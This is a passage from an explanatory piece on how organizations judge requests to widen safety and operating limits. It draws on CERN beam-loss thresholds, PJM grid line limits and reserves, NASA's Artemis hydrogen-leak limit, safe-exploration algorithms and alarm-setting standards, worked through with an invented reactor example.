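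*Beam Loss Monitors at LHC* (2016) describes a test that compares the settings in the reference database with those in the electronics that check signals against thresholds. If the test fails, or if nobody runs it, the system withholds permission for beam. An undocumented change to a threshold would therefore stop the machine.

According to *Machine Protection and Operation for LHC* (2016), CERN based the first of these limits on rather coarse estimates, then adjusted them during the first years of running and raised many. At the collimators, the blocks that absorb stray particles, staff first limited losses to well below the design power of 500 kW. They raised the thresholds to match the design only once they understood the machine and had it well under control.

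Dust particles falling into the beam were causing both quenches and needless dumps. Lower thresholds would have prevented more quenches but caused many more unnecessary dumps, and Lechner (2016) concluded that avoiding those dumps seemed better for the machine's availability than preventing every quench. Staff had already raised the factor from 0.333 to 0.499 in October 2015. If the master thresholds were still three times the quench level, this moved the trip point from about the quench level to one and a half times it.

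Raising the factor raises the thresholds for all averaging times together, but the dust events are short. For 2016, Lechner proposed tripling the underlying thresholds for the five shortest averaging times and returning the factor to 0.333. The trip level for short losses would be about twice its 2015 value, since 3 × 0.333 is about twice 0.499. For the longest losses, it would return to its earlier value. The proposal went to the machine-protection panel because it changed the underlying thresholds as well as the factor.

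Some requests to widen a limit are refused. In the 2023 run with lead nuclei, fast losses at collimators caused eight beam dumps, but staff kept the factor there at 0.4. CERN (2024) calls this prudent because it was still uncertain how much power the collimators could take.

The arrangement depends on CERN being able to estimate the level that causes damage separately from the level that only interrupts work. A plant with a single list of limits and no record of what each one protects cannot copy the arrangement until someone works out which limits prevent damage and which prevent interruptions.

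### A dispute over line limits

At PJM Interconnection, which runs the power grid and wholesale electricity market in 13 US states and the District of Columbia, the argument is over the authority to tighten limits. PJM's dispatch software is a controller that, every few minutes, picks the cheapest output for each power station while keeping the flow on each transmission line within a limit.

The owner of a line supplies its rating, which depends on how much power the wire can carry without exceeding its maximum temperature. That amount varies with the weather (Federal Register, 2022). PJM's dispatchers then decide what share of the rating the software may use. *Transmission Constraint Control Logic and Penalty Factors* (Marcino and Canchi, 2018) gives the example of a line rated at 100 megawatts (MW) with a control percentage of 95%, which makes the target 95 MW. The software holds the flow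 at 95 MW by running more expensive power stations in better locations, and the line's shadow price is $500 per megawatt-hour (MWh).

Reducing the flow on a line can be very expensive, because changing a station's output changes that flow by only a fraction as much. Suppose energy costs $40 per MWh and a station that could help charges $60. If each extra MWh from the station takes 0.05 MWh off the line, relief costs $20 divided by 0.05, or $400 per MWh. If it takes off only 0.01 MWh, relief costs $2,000 per MWh. PJM's default ceiling on this cost, the transmission constraint penalty factor, is also $2,000. When relief would cost more, the software lets the flow exceed the target, with a penalty proportional to the excess.

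In a second example from Marcino and Canchi, the dispatcher enters 90%, which sets the target at 90 MW, but the software can reduce the flow only to 95 MW at an acceptable cost. The flow exceeds the target even though it is 5 MW below the line's rating. In 2018, PJM's software would then raise the target to 95 MW and solve the problem again, which gave a shadow price of $1,200. Marcino, of PJM, and Canchi, of the company that monitors its market, wrote that this practice could understate a local shortage, and presented a proposal to end it. The penalty factor now sets the price, so the same entry would produce a shadow price of $2,000. For a customer whose every extra MWh adds a tenth of a MWh to that line, the limit would add $200 per MWh to the price, compared with $120 under the old practice.

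The monitor, Monitoring Analytics, is independent of PJM's management and answers to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Since 2015 it has recommended that PJM end discretionary reductions in the limits it gives the software. It also wants PJM to state what triggers the penalty factors, which line ratings apply and how long a violation may last. The monitor can't impose these changes.

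Its evidence is the growing share of the price that it attributes to penalty factors. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026), and the latest figures come from its *Market Monitor Report* (2026).

| Period | Average price per MWh | Part due to penalty factors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $33.74 | $3.01 | 8.9% |
| 2025 | $50.73 | $5.65 | 11.1% |
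| January to June 2026 | $72.54 | $14.75 | 20.3% |

In the first half of 2026 that part cost buyers about $6.0 billion, up $3.9 billion from a year earlier. (The monitor's summary gives $3.9 billion as the total, but its table shows that this is the increase.) Winter Storm Fern had a large effect on the half-year figures, since most of the violations on 500-kilovolt lines, the voltage class with the most violations, happened during it.

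A penalty also applies when a line exceeds its full rating, so these amounts don't directly measure the effect of the dispatchers' reductions. According to the monitor's counts, PJM had reduced the limit in 95% of the violations on 500-kilovolt lines and in 74% of those on 230-kilovolt lines, which together made up about two thirds of all violations. The typical reduction was 5%. The monitor also judges that penalty factors triggered by reduced limits are wrongly applied about 94% of the time, but its presentation doesn't define "wrongly."

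PJM (2025) replies that its dispatchers do not alter the owners' ratings. They lower the percentage because reliability standards give them a fixed time to bring a line back within its limit. The reply cites stations that respond late or too little, sudden changes in wind and solar output, unexpected power flows to and from neighboring grids, and unanticipated demand. Lowering the percentage makes the software start adjusting power stations' output earlier.

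PJM also disputes the monitor's method. It says the monitor appears to have calculated the counterfactual without rerunning the dispatch software, and that even a rerun would miss how power stations would have responded to different instructions. For example, suppose a dispatcher cuts a 100 MW limit to 95, and the flow settles at 95. Restoring the limit to 100 and leaving everything else as recorded gives no violation and a much lower price. But without the cut, the stations would have received their instructions later, and the flow might have reached 103, triggering the penalty anyway.

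The objection weakens the monitor's cost estimate but doesn't show that the reductions were necessary, and PJM doesn't say in its reply how many overloads they prevented. Recording the reason for each reduction, how long it lasted and the highest flow that followed could narrow the dispute. If flows often reached 99% of the rating after a 5% cut, the margin was absorbing real errors, but if they consistently stayed at 95%, a smaller cut would probably have been enough.

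### Pressure from outside the control room

In the hypothetical reactor example, the company that runs the plant would also collect the $80. PJM's dispatchers do not have that incentive, because the savings from a looser line limit would go to electricity buyers. The pressure on them comes through the monitor, companies that buy power, and FERC.

PJM's other precautions face the same pressure. During Fern, PJM ordered power stations to start well ahead of need, in case they could not get fuel or start in the cold. *Winter Storm Fern* (Romero Luna, 2026), an analysis by the monitor, reports that payments to stations whose market revenue did not cover their costs reached $805 million in ten days. In March, PJM (2026) replied to retail electricity suppliers who had complained about bearing such costs, defending the early starts but sharing the concern about the charges.

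In that case the monitor supplied evidence for the precaution. Romero Luna credits PJM's conservative actions with cutting fuel-related outages from about 9,500 MW at the peak of the earlier storm Elliott to about 1,600 MW at the peak of Fern. The storms differed, so the comparison is rough, but it gives the people who paid the $805 million some idea of the benefit. Dispatchers who lower line limits have no comparable figure for the benefit of doing so.

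PJM's second lever already has more explicit rules. Dispatchers may soften a single line's limit by lowering its penalty factor. *Transmission Constraint Penalty Factors* (Handlin, 2022), a presentation by a PJM shift supervisor, explains that they do this because, at $2,000, the software may move many stations that each give the line little relief. These large swings can upset the balance between supply and demand across the grid. The tariff, the set of market rules that FERC approves, specifies when dispatchers may lower the factor, and PJM publishes every line on which they have done so. Larger departures go to FERC, which approved a temporary halt to the penalty rules on Virginia's Northern Neck peninsula (RTO Insider, *Transmission constraint penalty factor (TCPF)*).

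Dispatchers in one control room thus have two ways to change how strictly the software enforces a line's limit. They change the penalty under published conditions, but they rely much more on their own judgment to set the percentage. PJM (2023), in a draft of its market manual, describes the software's aim as meeting the limit that dispatchers are trying to hold, so they choose that limit.

### California's published reasons

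California's grid operator, CAISO, also adjusts line limits by hand. *Market Manual Adjustment*, part of its regular market reporting, lists four reasons: to match calculated flows to measured ones, to allow for differences between the day-ahead and real-time calculations, to keep a reliability margin on certain lines, and to deal with faulty measurements. It also reports how often CAISO adjusted limits during the month and the smallest and largest adjustments on each line.

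Adjusting a limit to match metered flows is a different kind of decision from setting a reliability margin. Suppose the software calculates 95 MW on a line where the meters show 100. If the software let its calculated flow reach the line's 100 MW rating, the real flow would be about 105 MW. Lowering the software's limit to 95 MW keeps the real flow within the rating, and an engineer can check that correction against the meter readings. A reliability margin involves a judgment about how much money to spend on avoiding an overload, so the buyers and the regulator have a stronger claim to be heard.

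PJM's reasons are closer to the margin type, because they concern events that might happen before power stations respond. When an organization records both types under one heading, outsiders have trouble telling which adjustments are open to argument.

### Central approval or local discretion

The case for central control is strongest where local decisions combine, as they did before the Zeebrugge ferry capsized. A single reviewer might see every department's changes, which no shift supervisor can. The guidance to the US rule warns that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent unless someone sets and monitors a time limit. Central rules can also reduce the number of requests for changes. CERN staff made the threshold families for superconducting magnets more uniform during a long shutdown, and according to their 2021 workshop summary, this kept threshold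 changes to a minimum in the next run.

The argument for local discretion is that dispatchers and operators can see what is happening at the time. A dispatcher may know that a station has ignored its last two instructions, but a committee that meets next month can't use that fact. PJM (2023), defending its conduct in Winter Storm Elliott, argued that reviewers should judge a decision by the facts known at the time, and that refusing operators appropriate deference would undermine public policy. PJM had an interest in that outcome, but its first point is sound for reviews of limit changes too. It also makes records made at the time more important, because nobody can reconstruct what a dispatcher knew from the price alone.

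Operators also resort to workarounds when authority is slow or missing. Clamping is one example, since operators can change a controller's limits but not its prices. PJM's percentage may be another. In its reply, PJM calls lowering the percentage a tool that dispatchers "must use today" to get power stations moving in time, which suggests that the software doesn't represent slow response well. Forbidding the reductions without fixing the software would leave the delay in place, and dispatchers would look for another setting to change. PJM could meet the monitor's demand more easily if it first gave the software a better model of how its power stations respond.

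Central bodies can shorten the wait without giving up approval. *ECR approval information* (Holzer, 2015) describes CERN's procedure, which has one route for scheduled threshold changes and a quicker one for minor unscheduled changes. On the quicker route, the expert gets approval from a small machine-protection panel by email or in conversation, makes the change, and writes the formal request afterwards. Holzer also proposed a single mailing list to tell the engineers in charge of the accelerator, the machine coordinators and the protection specialists about changes to a factor. The same expert decides which route a change takes, so someone else needs to check from time to time that the changes treated as minor were minor.

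Authority can also depend on whether a change tightens or loosens the limit. Operators can tighten a limit or stop the plant at once, while loosening needs someone else's approval. This suits the reactor, where a wrong tightening wastes some feed and a wrong loosening might destroy the vessel. PJM's experience shows that caution also costs money, often other people's, and that a precaution that needs no approval can stay in force for years. Requiring approval to tighten would defeat the purpose, but a tightened limit can carry a recorded reason and an expiry date, after which the original value returns unless the limit's owner renews the change. PJM has set a test of this general kind for ending a temporary increase in its power reserves.

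## Judging a request to widen a limit

Suppose the process engineer at the invented reactor asks the unit manager to raise the controller limit from 400 to 402 °C. The manager owns the limit and has to give an answer that somebody else can check later. Four questions cover most of what matters:

1. Why does the limit have its present value?
2. What has changed since the plant chose that value?
3. What evidence bears on the new value?
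4. What would reverse the change?

The order helps because each answer narrows the next question. A test at 402 °C is useful evidence only if it checks for the danger the 400 °C limit guards against, and nobody can judge that without knowing what the danger is.

### The old reason and what has changed

In a plant with good records, the manager can look up how the designers divided the 15 degrees between the limit and the trip. They might have allowed 3 degrees for thermometer error, 8 for the largest temperature rise they expected from a disturbance, and 4 for anything they had overlooked. Without such a record, the limit is harder to judge. It may have been tightened after an upset that everyone has forgotten, in which case going back to the earlier value needs little justification. But it may also guard against a hazard that only a retired engineer remembers, so the manager has to find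 the reason in the hazard study or ask the equipment's maker before going any further.

Suppose next that the plant has fitted a thermometer accurate to 1 degree instead of 3. Two of the 15 degrees of margin are no longer needed, so the reactor is about as safe at 402 °C as it used to be at 400 °C. If instead only the product's price has risen, the shadow price of the limit is higher, but the reactor still heats up just as fast after a disturbance. The engineer is then asking the plant to accept less protection in return for more money. That can be a reasonable trade, but the engineer should describe it as one in the request.

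Knowledge can also change while the plant stays the same, as when a new test shows that the danger begins further beyond the limit than the designers thought. The manager should ask what has got worse, too. If the fuel valve now closes more slowly, or the night shift has lost an operator, the 4 spare degrees may already be needed.

### What the gain has to outweigh

The 2 degrees earn $1.4 million a year, at $0.70 million per degree. If a serious accident would cost $200 million, counting injuries, damage and lost production, the change pays on average only when it adds less than 0.7 percentage points (1.4/200) to the yearly chance of an accident.

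That is a very permissive test. If the chance of an accident at 400 °C was 1 in 10,000 a year, it could grow about seventyfold before the change stopped being profitable on average. The test also weighs the company's $1.4 million gain against all the harm, although workers and neighbors bear part of that harm. A request that passes may therefore still be unacceptable to the people at risk, and a request that fails is bad even for the company.

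The result also depends on its inputs: if an accident would cost $1 billion, the change breaks even at 0.14 points. The gain should include only what the plant cannot get more safely. If better tuning of the controller would earn $1.0 million of the $1.4 million without moving the limit, the wider limit is worth $0.4 million and breaks even at 0.2 points.

### What a clean record can show

The engineer may point out that a sister plant has run at 402 °C for years without an accident. To see how much that proves, treat each year as an independent trial with the same chance *p* of an accident. The chance of *n* years in a row without one is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that the record leaves plausible, by the usual 95% standard, is the value at which a clean record would still happen 5% of the time:

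(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper bound on the chance of failure after *n* trials without one, and statisticians call it the rule of three. The true chance may be far lower, but the record alone can't show that.

The plant would need about 430 accident-free years to rule out an accident risk of 0.7% a year, because the upper bound on the yearly risk after *n* accident-free years is about 3/*n*. After 50 such years, the bound would still be about 6%. Forty-three similar reactors could accumulate 430 years of operation in a decade, but their records could be pooled only if they all ran equally close to their trips and their owners reported every accident.

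Counting days instead of years does not help, because the width of the margin matters only during a disturbance, and most days don't have one. On a quiet day, the reactor would have stayed below its trip whether it ran at 402 °C or 408 °C. Suppose it has run at 402 °C for 400 days without a trip, and 8 of those days brought a disturbance large enough to test the margin. Treating every day as a trial gives an upper bound of 0.75% a day on the chance of a trip. Counting only the disturbances gives *n* = 8, which is too small for the 3/*n* shortcut, and the full formula gives a bound of 31% per disturbance. From this record, we can't rule out that nearly one such disturbance in three would trip the reactor.

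| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the chance of failure per trial |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 430 | 0.7% |

The plant can assess the risk with less data by splitting the accident into steps. Suppose a serious accident requires a disturbance that raises the temperature to 415 °C and a trip that then fails, which happens once in every 100 demands. An added accident risk of 0.7% a year then corresponds to 0.7 extra demands on the trip each year. At 8 disturbances in 400 days, the reactor has about 7.3 a year, so the wider limit breaks even if about one more disturbance in ten reaches the trip. About 30 disturbances in a row without a trip would rule out an increase that large, and collecting them would take about four years instead of 430.

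The shorter wait depends on the figure of 1 in 100, which needs its own evidence. By the rule of three, that means about 300 tests of the trip without a failure. A plant that tests monthly would need 25 years, so it has to use records from other plants with the same device. The figure also doesn't apply while a maintenance crew has the trip bypassed.

The peak temperature in each disturbance is also useful, because the table counts both 404 °C and 414 °C as successes, but 414 °C is a warning. Staff can also cause small disturbances on purpose, such as by cutting the feed briefly on a day when extra people are in the control room. A week of such tests can produce more trials than a year of waiting, although it covers only the kinds of disturbance that someone thought to try.

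### Writing down what would reverse the change

The trigger for returning to the old limit has to be something staff will see within months, so a promise to return after an accident is useless. For the reactor, the approval could require a return to 400 °C if any disturbance takes the temperature above 410 °C, a larger rise than the 8 degrees the designers allowed. It could also require a return if the new thermometer drifts by more than a degree, and set an end date after which the manager has to approve the wider limit again.

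Engineers should write these conditions before the change, while nobody depends on the extra output. Once the sales department has promised customers another 2 tonnes an hour, going back to 400 °C means breaking a contract, and people are more likely to dismiss a peak of 411 °C as a faulty reading. Programming the controller to restore the old limit automatically can avoid some of the argument over whether to go back.

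### NASA's hydrogen limit

NASA recently widened a safety limit fourfold based on tests. Its Moon rocket, the Space Launch System, burns liquid hydrogen, which flows in through two lines that plug into the base of the rocket and pull away at liftoff. The seals around these lines sometimes leak, and the escaped hydrogen collects in a cavity between the ground plate and the rocket plate, where sensors measure its concentration.

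For Artemis I, the uncrewed flight in November 2022, the highest permitted hydrogen concentration was 4%. *NASA teams take SLS through fueling test to inform launch date* (Gebhardt, 2022) explains that hydrogen becomes a fire concern in ordinary air at about that level. The limit was cautious because NASA fills the cavity with helium, which keeps out the oxygen that a fire needs.

The 4% limit constrained operations. In a 2022 rehearsal, an operator opened a vent valve just in time to hold the reading at 3.9%, according to NASASpaceflight's *Artemis 1 launch team overcomes obstacles to complete WDR test objectives* (2022). During a launch attempt that September, the reading reached 8%, repeated attempts to reseat the seal failed, and NASA called off the launch.

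Before Artemis II, the first flight with a crew, the rocket program ran tests on the cavity and its gas. Clark (2026), in *NASA has a new problem to fix before the next Artemis II*, reports that John Honeycutt, the program's former manager and now chair of the mission's management team, said the testers introduced hydrogen to find out when it would ignite, and "at 16 percent, you could not." Aerospace America reports that an outside agency did this work. NASA raised the limit to 16%.

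NASA first fueled the Artemis II rocket on February 2, 2026, during a countdown rehearsal. Hydrogen began leaking when the team increased its flow. The leak reading ranged from 12 to 14%, according to AmericaSpace's *What Happened at Artemis-2 Wet Dress Rehearsal, and What is Next*. Axios' *Fuel leak pushes NASA's Artemis II launch* describes how, when the reading reached 16%, the team stopped the flow, let the connector warm up so that the seal could settle, and tried again. The team was then able to fill the tanks. With 5 minutes and 15 seconds left, the hydrogen tank came up to launch pressure and the leak jumped past the limit. The software that runs the final countdown stopped the countdown automatically, NASA (2026) reported, and the agency gave up its February launch dates.

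Technicians replaced two seals, and in the second rehearsal, on February 19, the reading peaked at 1.6% (Clark 2026, *After fueling test, optimism grows for March launch of Artemis II*). A new problem then ruled out the March dates as well, according to Spaceflight Now, and the rocket launched with its four astronauts at 6:35 p.m. on April 1 (NASA 2026, *Artemis II Flight Update*).

NASA's approach had several strengths. It tested the hazard itself instead of relying on past uneventful fuelings as evidence of safety. It changed the limit between missions, when no countdown was running. When the leak passed 16%, the software enforced the new limit without waiting for approval, and managers gave up a month of launch dates and repaired the seals. The higher limit also let the team find out that day what happened to the seal at launch pressure. Under the 4% rule, a leak of 12 to 14% would have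 ended the rehearsal before the tank was full.

The old limit protects against failures that the new one does not, though. Gas with 4% hydrogen only becomes more dilute as it mixes with air, so the old limit was safe even if the inert gas failed or the mixture escaped from the cavity. Gas with 16% hydrogen that mixes with an equal volume of air becomes 8% hydrogen and about 10% oxygen, which can burn. The new limit is therefore safe only while the inert gas works. A reversal condition based on this reason would return the limit to 4% whenever the flow of that gas is in doubt.

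Outsiders also can't easily tell how much margin remains. Neither Honeycutt nor the launch director, Charlie Blackwell-Thompson, is quoted giving the number of ignition attempts or the concentration at which the hydrogen finally ignited. If thirty attempts at 16% had all failed, the chance of the next one succeeding could still be as high as about 10%. Press accounts also differ on the gas in the cavity, since those from 2022 mention helium and Spaceflight Now's *Moon mission fueling test concludes with no major problems* (2026) mentions nitrogen. The limit should come from tests with the gas that will be in the cavity on launch day.

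NASA was also under pressure to launch. The mission could leave on only about five days a month, and the same kind of leak had delayed Artemis I for months. Clark writes that NASA used the three years between the flights to "get comfortable with a more significant hydrogen leak" instead of fixing it. That is partly unfair, because Axios lists repairs NASA made in those years, including a modified valve and new hoses. But Honeycutt told Dinner (2026), in *NASA had 3 years to fix fuel leaks*, that officials could not test the repairs very realistically on the ground, and the leak caught them off guard. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, has since promised to redesign the connector before Artemis III.

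The schedule probably influenced what NASA chose to test more than it influenced the results. With unlimited time, NASA might have redesigned the connector first and kept the 4% limit, which the new seals met easily in the second rehearsal. The successful launch also provides little evidence about the 16% limit, because the flight didn't test that limit if the seals were as tight on April 1 as they had been in February.

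### PJM's test for relaxing a reserve requirement

Unlike NASA, which could test its cavity at any time, PJM has to judge its power reserves mainly by what happens when something on the grid fails. The limit is a minimum amount of synchronized reserve, which is extra power that units already connected to the grid can deliver within ten minutes. Customers who agree to cut their use at short notice can provide part of this reserve. PJM must hold enough to cover the loss of the largest single source of supply. National reliability standards give PJM 15 minutes to recover from such a loss, and PJM (2026) cites this deadline as the reason for its concern about reserves that fail to respond.

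In May 2023 PJM raised its minimum synchronized reserve from 100% to 130% of the largest unit because units were delivering less of their expected reserve in emergencies. They had delivered 70% on average before PJM changed its reserve pricing in October 2022, and 54% afterwards (Hatch, 2025, *Synchronized Reserve Requirement for Reliability*, a presentation by PJM's senior manager of dispatch). The extra reserve roughly makes up for the decline, since 130% of 54% is about 70%.

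The addition also raises other costs. Monitoring Analytics (2026) points out that a higher synchronized requirement raises the primary reserve requirement, which PJM sets at 150% of the synchronized one. Offline units that can start quickly also count toward the primary requirement. If the largest unit produces 1,500 MW, the addition raises the synchronized requirement from 1,500 to 1,950 MW and the primary requirement from 2,250 to 2,925 MW. The monitor has recommended removing the addition.

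PJM called the addition temporary. In March 2025, nearly two years after imposing it, PJM presented a test for reducing it. The test uses the average response over three emergencies:

| Average response | Change to the 30% addition |
|---|---|
| Above 95% | Cut by 30 points |
| Above 85% | Cut by 20 points |
| Above 75% | Cut by 10 points |
| 70 to 75% | None |
| Below 70% | Raise by 10 points, but never above 30% |

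This provides for reversal better than most approvals do, because the same numbers are used to decide both when to relax the limit and when to restore it. PJM also reserved the right to act sooner if performance was poor.

The details are weaker. In March only emergencies that lasted ten minutes or more counted. By May, Hatch was also counting shorter ones, but only if units delivered at least 75% of their assignments. This is partly reasonable, since a slow unit may not have had time to respond fully in a six-minute emergency, and units don't have to refund payments for a shortfall in a short one. But the rule adds only the good short events to the average. For example, if one long emergency brings a 72% response and four short ones bring 60, 80, 55 and 82%, the three that count average 78%, which would lead to a cut in the addition. All five average just under 70%, which would lead to an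 increase.

PJM has also described the test inconsistently. In its August 2025 reply to the market monitor, PJM wrote that it needed at least five consecutive emergencies with an adequate response, and gave 95 to 100% as an example of adequate, but the presentation it cited sets out the three-event average. The five-event version is much stricter, because a single response of 80% would restart the count. It would still be weak evidence, since after five successes in a row the chance that the next emergency goes badly could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Anyone checking later whether PJM relaxed the requirement too early would first have to settle which test applied.

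Trials are also scarce. Kimmel (2026), in *2026 Second Quarter Synchronized Reserve Performance*, counts eight emergencies in the first half of 2026, all before April, and only one lasted ten minutes. In that one, power stations delivered 69% of what PJM had assigned them and customers delivered 78%, or 71% combined. Across all eight, power stations delivered 48%.

PJM appears to have relaxed the requirement by one step. *Reserve Certainty Senior Task Force Overview and Proposal First Read* (Barrett, August 2026) gave the multiplier as "currently 1.2," an addition of 20% instead of 30%. PJM's test allows this cut when the average response is between 75 and 85%. At a response of 71%, a requirement of 120% of the largest unit delivers about 85% of it, so the grid still relies on other reserves for the rest.

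Barrett also presented a proposal to make the multiplier permanent and tie it to measured performance. PJM's members were to vote on it in September and November, before a filing with FERC in December. The minimum would rise and fall by formula, so nobody would have to remember to end a temporary measure. But the formula would rely on the same few emergencies, and the choice of which ones to count would matter even more.

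### Widening a limit by algorithm

Some controllers can widen their own limits step by step, using measurements from each step to decide how far the next may go. The best-known method is SafeOpt, a form of Bayesian optimization, which looks for a system's best setting when each trial takes a lot of time or money. Bayesian optimization uses the trials so far to estimate how well untried settings would perform and how uncertain each estimate is, then picks the next trial accordingly. SafeOpt also requires every trial to be safe with high probability. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor, CoLSafe, that needs less computing.

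In the reactor, the setting would be the controller limit. Staff could measure safety by applying a standard disturbance, such as a short cut in the feed, and recording how far the temperature stays below the 415 °C trip. They might require a margin of at least 3 degrees. The method needs a setting already known to be safe and a figure for how quickly the margin can change as the limit changes. Suppose 400 °C is known to be safe, and engineers are sure that each extra degree on the limit reduces the margin by at most 2 degrees.

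At 400 °C the disturbance takes the reactor to 407 °C, which leaves 8 degrees of room. The measurement could be off by 1, so the algorithm uses 7. At 402 °C the room can be at most 4 degrees smaller, which still leaves 3, so 402 °C is allowed and 403 °C is not. Staff run the test again at 402 °C and find 6 degrees of room, so the algorithm uses 5 and allows one more degree. At 403 °C the test shows 5 degrees of room, so the algorithm uses 4 and allows another half degree. The steps keep shrinking, and the limit settles just below 404 °C.

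In symbols, if *l* is the cautious estimate of safety at a tested setting *a*, *L* is the fastest rate at which safety can change, and *c* is the required minimum, then an untested setting *b* counts as safe when

*l* − *L* × |*a* − *b*| ≥ *c*

CoLSafe and SafeOpt both choose each trial from settings already classified as safe. They consider settings that might perform better than the best so far and settings that might show that more are safe, then pick the one with the most uncertain estimate. They stop when the safe region has stopped growing and the remaining uncertainty is small enough. To estimate the values, SafeOpt uses a statistical model whose computing time grows, in its simplest form, with the cube of the number of trials, while CoLSafe takes a weighted average of nearby results. Baumann and colleagues tried CoLSafe on a seven-jointed robot arm that had to reach a target without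 hitting an obstacle. In simulation, CoLSafe's safe region reached full size within 60 trials, well ahead of SafeOpt's.

These methods need far fewer trials than the rule of three because they measure how close each trial comes to the safety limit, not just whether it fails. But they depend on assumptions that people have to supply. Baumann and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user chooses, CoLSafe never breaks a safety limit during its search and ends close to the best setting it can safely reach. The proof requires a starting set that is actually safe, a correct value for *L*, and measurement errors that average out to zero and are rarely large.

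The value of *L* is the most delicate of these. If the engineers had entered 1 instead of 2 for the reactor, the first step would have gone to 404 °C. If the room was in fact shrinking by 2 degrees for each degree added to the limit, the test there would have used up all 8 degrees and tripped the furnace. SafeOpt can use a bound on how irregular the unknown function can be instead of *L*, but Baumann and colleagues argue that *L* is easier to understand. An engineer might estimate *L* from physics or past data, but past data come from the range where the plant has already run, so they would not show a reaction that speeds up sharply above 403 °C.

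The assumption about errors excludes rare events. Testing a standard cut in the feed shows how the reactor responds to that cut, but not how it would respond to a cooling failure on a day when the feed is also unusually reactive. Repeating the test does not make such an event part of the measurement error. The chosen probability also covers only one search. If a plant accepts a 5% chance of breaking a limit in each search and starts a new search every year, the chance of at least one violation in ten years can reach 40%.

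Neither algorithm reclassifies a setting as unsafe after counting it as safe, because the proof assumes that the system stays the same. But a reactor's catalyst ages and its thermometers drift, so 403.5 °C may be safe in March and unsafe in October. Engineers who use such a method have to add their own condition for reversing the result, for example by discarding old trials after each change of catalyst and starting again from 400 °C.

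## Changing an alarm limit

Even a sound increase in the controller limit moves the reactor closer to its 405 °C alarm. The alarm sounds much more often at 402 °C than it did at 400 °C, and eventually someone suggests raising the alarm limit. Judging that suggestion requires knowing how the plant's engineers chose 405 °C.

### Working back from the consequence

To set an alarm, engineers start with the event the operator is supposed to prevent, which in the invented reactor is the trip at 415 °C, and work out how the operator would respond. Suppose the fuel valve sticks, so the controller can't cut the fuel and the operator has to send a colleague outside to close a hand valve. The operator takes one minute to notice the alarm and three to find the cause. The colleague takes three minutes to reach and close the valve, and the reactor keeps heating for another minute after that. The whole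 response takes eight minutes.

With the valve stuck, the temperature rises by 1 °C a minute. The highest acceptable alarm setting is therefore

415 − (1 °C a minute × 8 minutes) = 407 °C

An alarm at 405 °C gives the operator ten minutes before the trip, two more than necessary. An alarm at 412 °C leaves only three, so the operator is still looking for the cause when the furnace trips. IEC (2022), the International Electrotechnical Commission's alarm standard, calls the trip point the consequence threshold and the time available before it the allowable response time.

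The rate of rise matters as much as the distance. If the temperature climbed by 2 °C a minute, an alarm at 405 °C would leave only five minutes, so the plant would need a lower alarm setting or a faster or automatic response. Engineers usually leave the fastest rises to the interlock, because a person couldn't stop them in time at any alarm setting.

Moving the alarm to 412 °C leaves the trip in place but makes the plant depend on it more. Suppose a fuel valve sticks twice a year, and operators prevent nine trips in ten when they have ten minutes to respond but only one in ten when they have three. With the later alarm, the trip has to work 1.8 times a year instead of 0.2. If it fails once in 100 demands, as in the earlier example, the yearly chance of a serious accident rises by 1.6 percentage points. At $200 million an accident, the added risk costs $3.2 million a year on average, more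 than twice the $1.4 million the plant hoped to earn by running at 402 °C.

### Why the old alarm keeps sounding

A controller can hold the temperature more steadily than any shift crew and still set off the alarm more often. Suppose crews used to hold the reactor near 390 °C, with readings scattered around that by a standard deviation of 4 degrees. If the scatter follows a bell curve and the system takes one reading a minute, a reading passes the 405 °C alarm limit about once in eight days. The controller halves the standard deviation to 2 degrees but runs at 400 °C, so about nine readings a day pass the limit. If it runs at 402 °C, about 96 do. Real readings above the limit come in runs, so the operator would hear fewer separate alarms than that, but the proportions would be similar.

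The next table takes the controller at 402 °C and compares possible alarm settings.

| Alarm setting | Readings above it in normal running | Time before the trip at 1 °C a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 405 °C | 96 a day | 10 minutes |
| 407 °C | 9 a day | 8 minutes |
| 409 °C | 1 every 3 days | 6 minutes |
| 412 °C | 1 in about 7 years | 3 minutes |

Anyone who has to listen to the alarm will prefer the setting in the bottom row, and its drawback appears only when a valve sticks. None of the four settings gives the operator both eight minutes and a quiet control room.

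Other remedies use up less response time. The engineer can add a delay, so that the alarm sounds only after the temperature has stayed above 405 °C for two minutes. The delay uses up the two spare minutes but filters out every shorter spike. A deadband, the distance a reading must fall back before the alarm clears, keeps a reading that wobbles around the limit from setting off the alarm repeatedly, and it doesn't reduce response time. *Applying Alarm Management* (Alford et al., 2019) describes settings that change automatically with the state of the plant, such as a separate value for startup, so that operators don't get alarms for conditions they expect.

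The plant can also return the controller limit to 400 °C and set the alarm at 407 °C. Normal running would then trigger the alarm about once every three days, and the operator would still have the full eight minutes. A request to run at 402 °C should list the loss of this option as a disadvantage.

### What the alarm standards require

Two related standards for alarms in process plants, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, treat an alarm setting as a design decision with a written justification. The International Society of Automation (ISA) issued ISA-18.2 in 2009 and updated it in 2016. The current edition of IEC 62682, the international standard, dates from 2022.

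Under IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries*, a plant first writes an alarm philosophy, which states who is responsible for what, how engineers calculate settings and priorities, and how operators may silence an alarm. The plant then examines each proposed alarm and records the reason for it and the method used to set its value. ProcessOnline's *Alarming discoveries* adds that the record must include the recommended operator action and the consequence of doing nothing or doing the wrong thing. These records make up the master alarm database, the plant's authorized list of alarms.

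For the reactor, the entry might read:

- Setting: 405 °C, no delay
- Consequence if nobody acts: furnace trips at 415 °C
- Likely cause: fuel valve stuck open
- Action: close the hand valve on the fuel line
- Time needed: 8 minutes; time available: 10 minutes at 1 °C a minute
- Approved by: unit manager and safety department

Anyone who proposes 412 °C has to write "time available: 3 minutes" under "time needed: 8 minutes," which makes the conflict hard to overlook. Without that entry, the proposal would show only the old limit and the new one.

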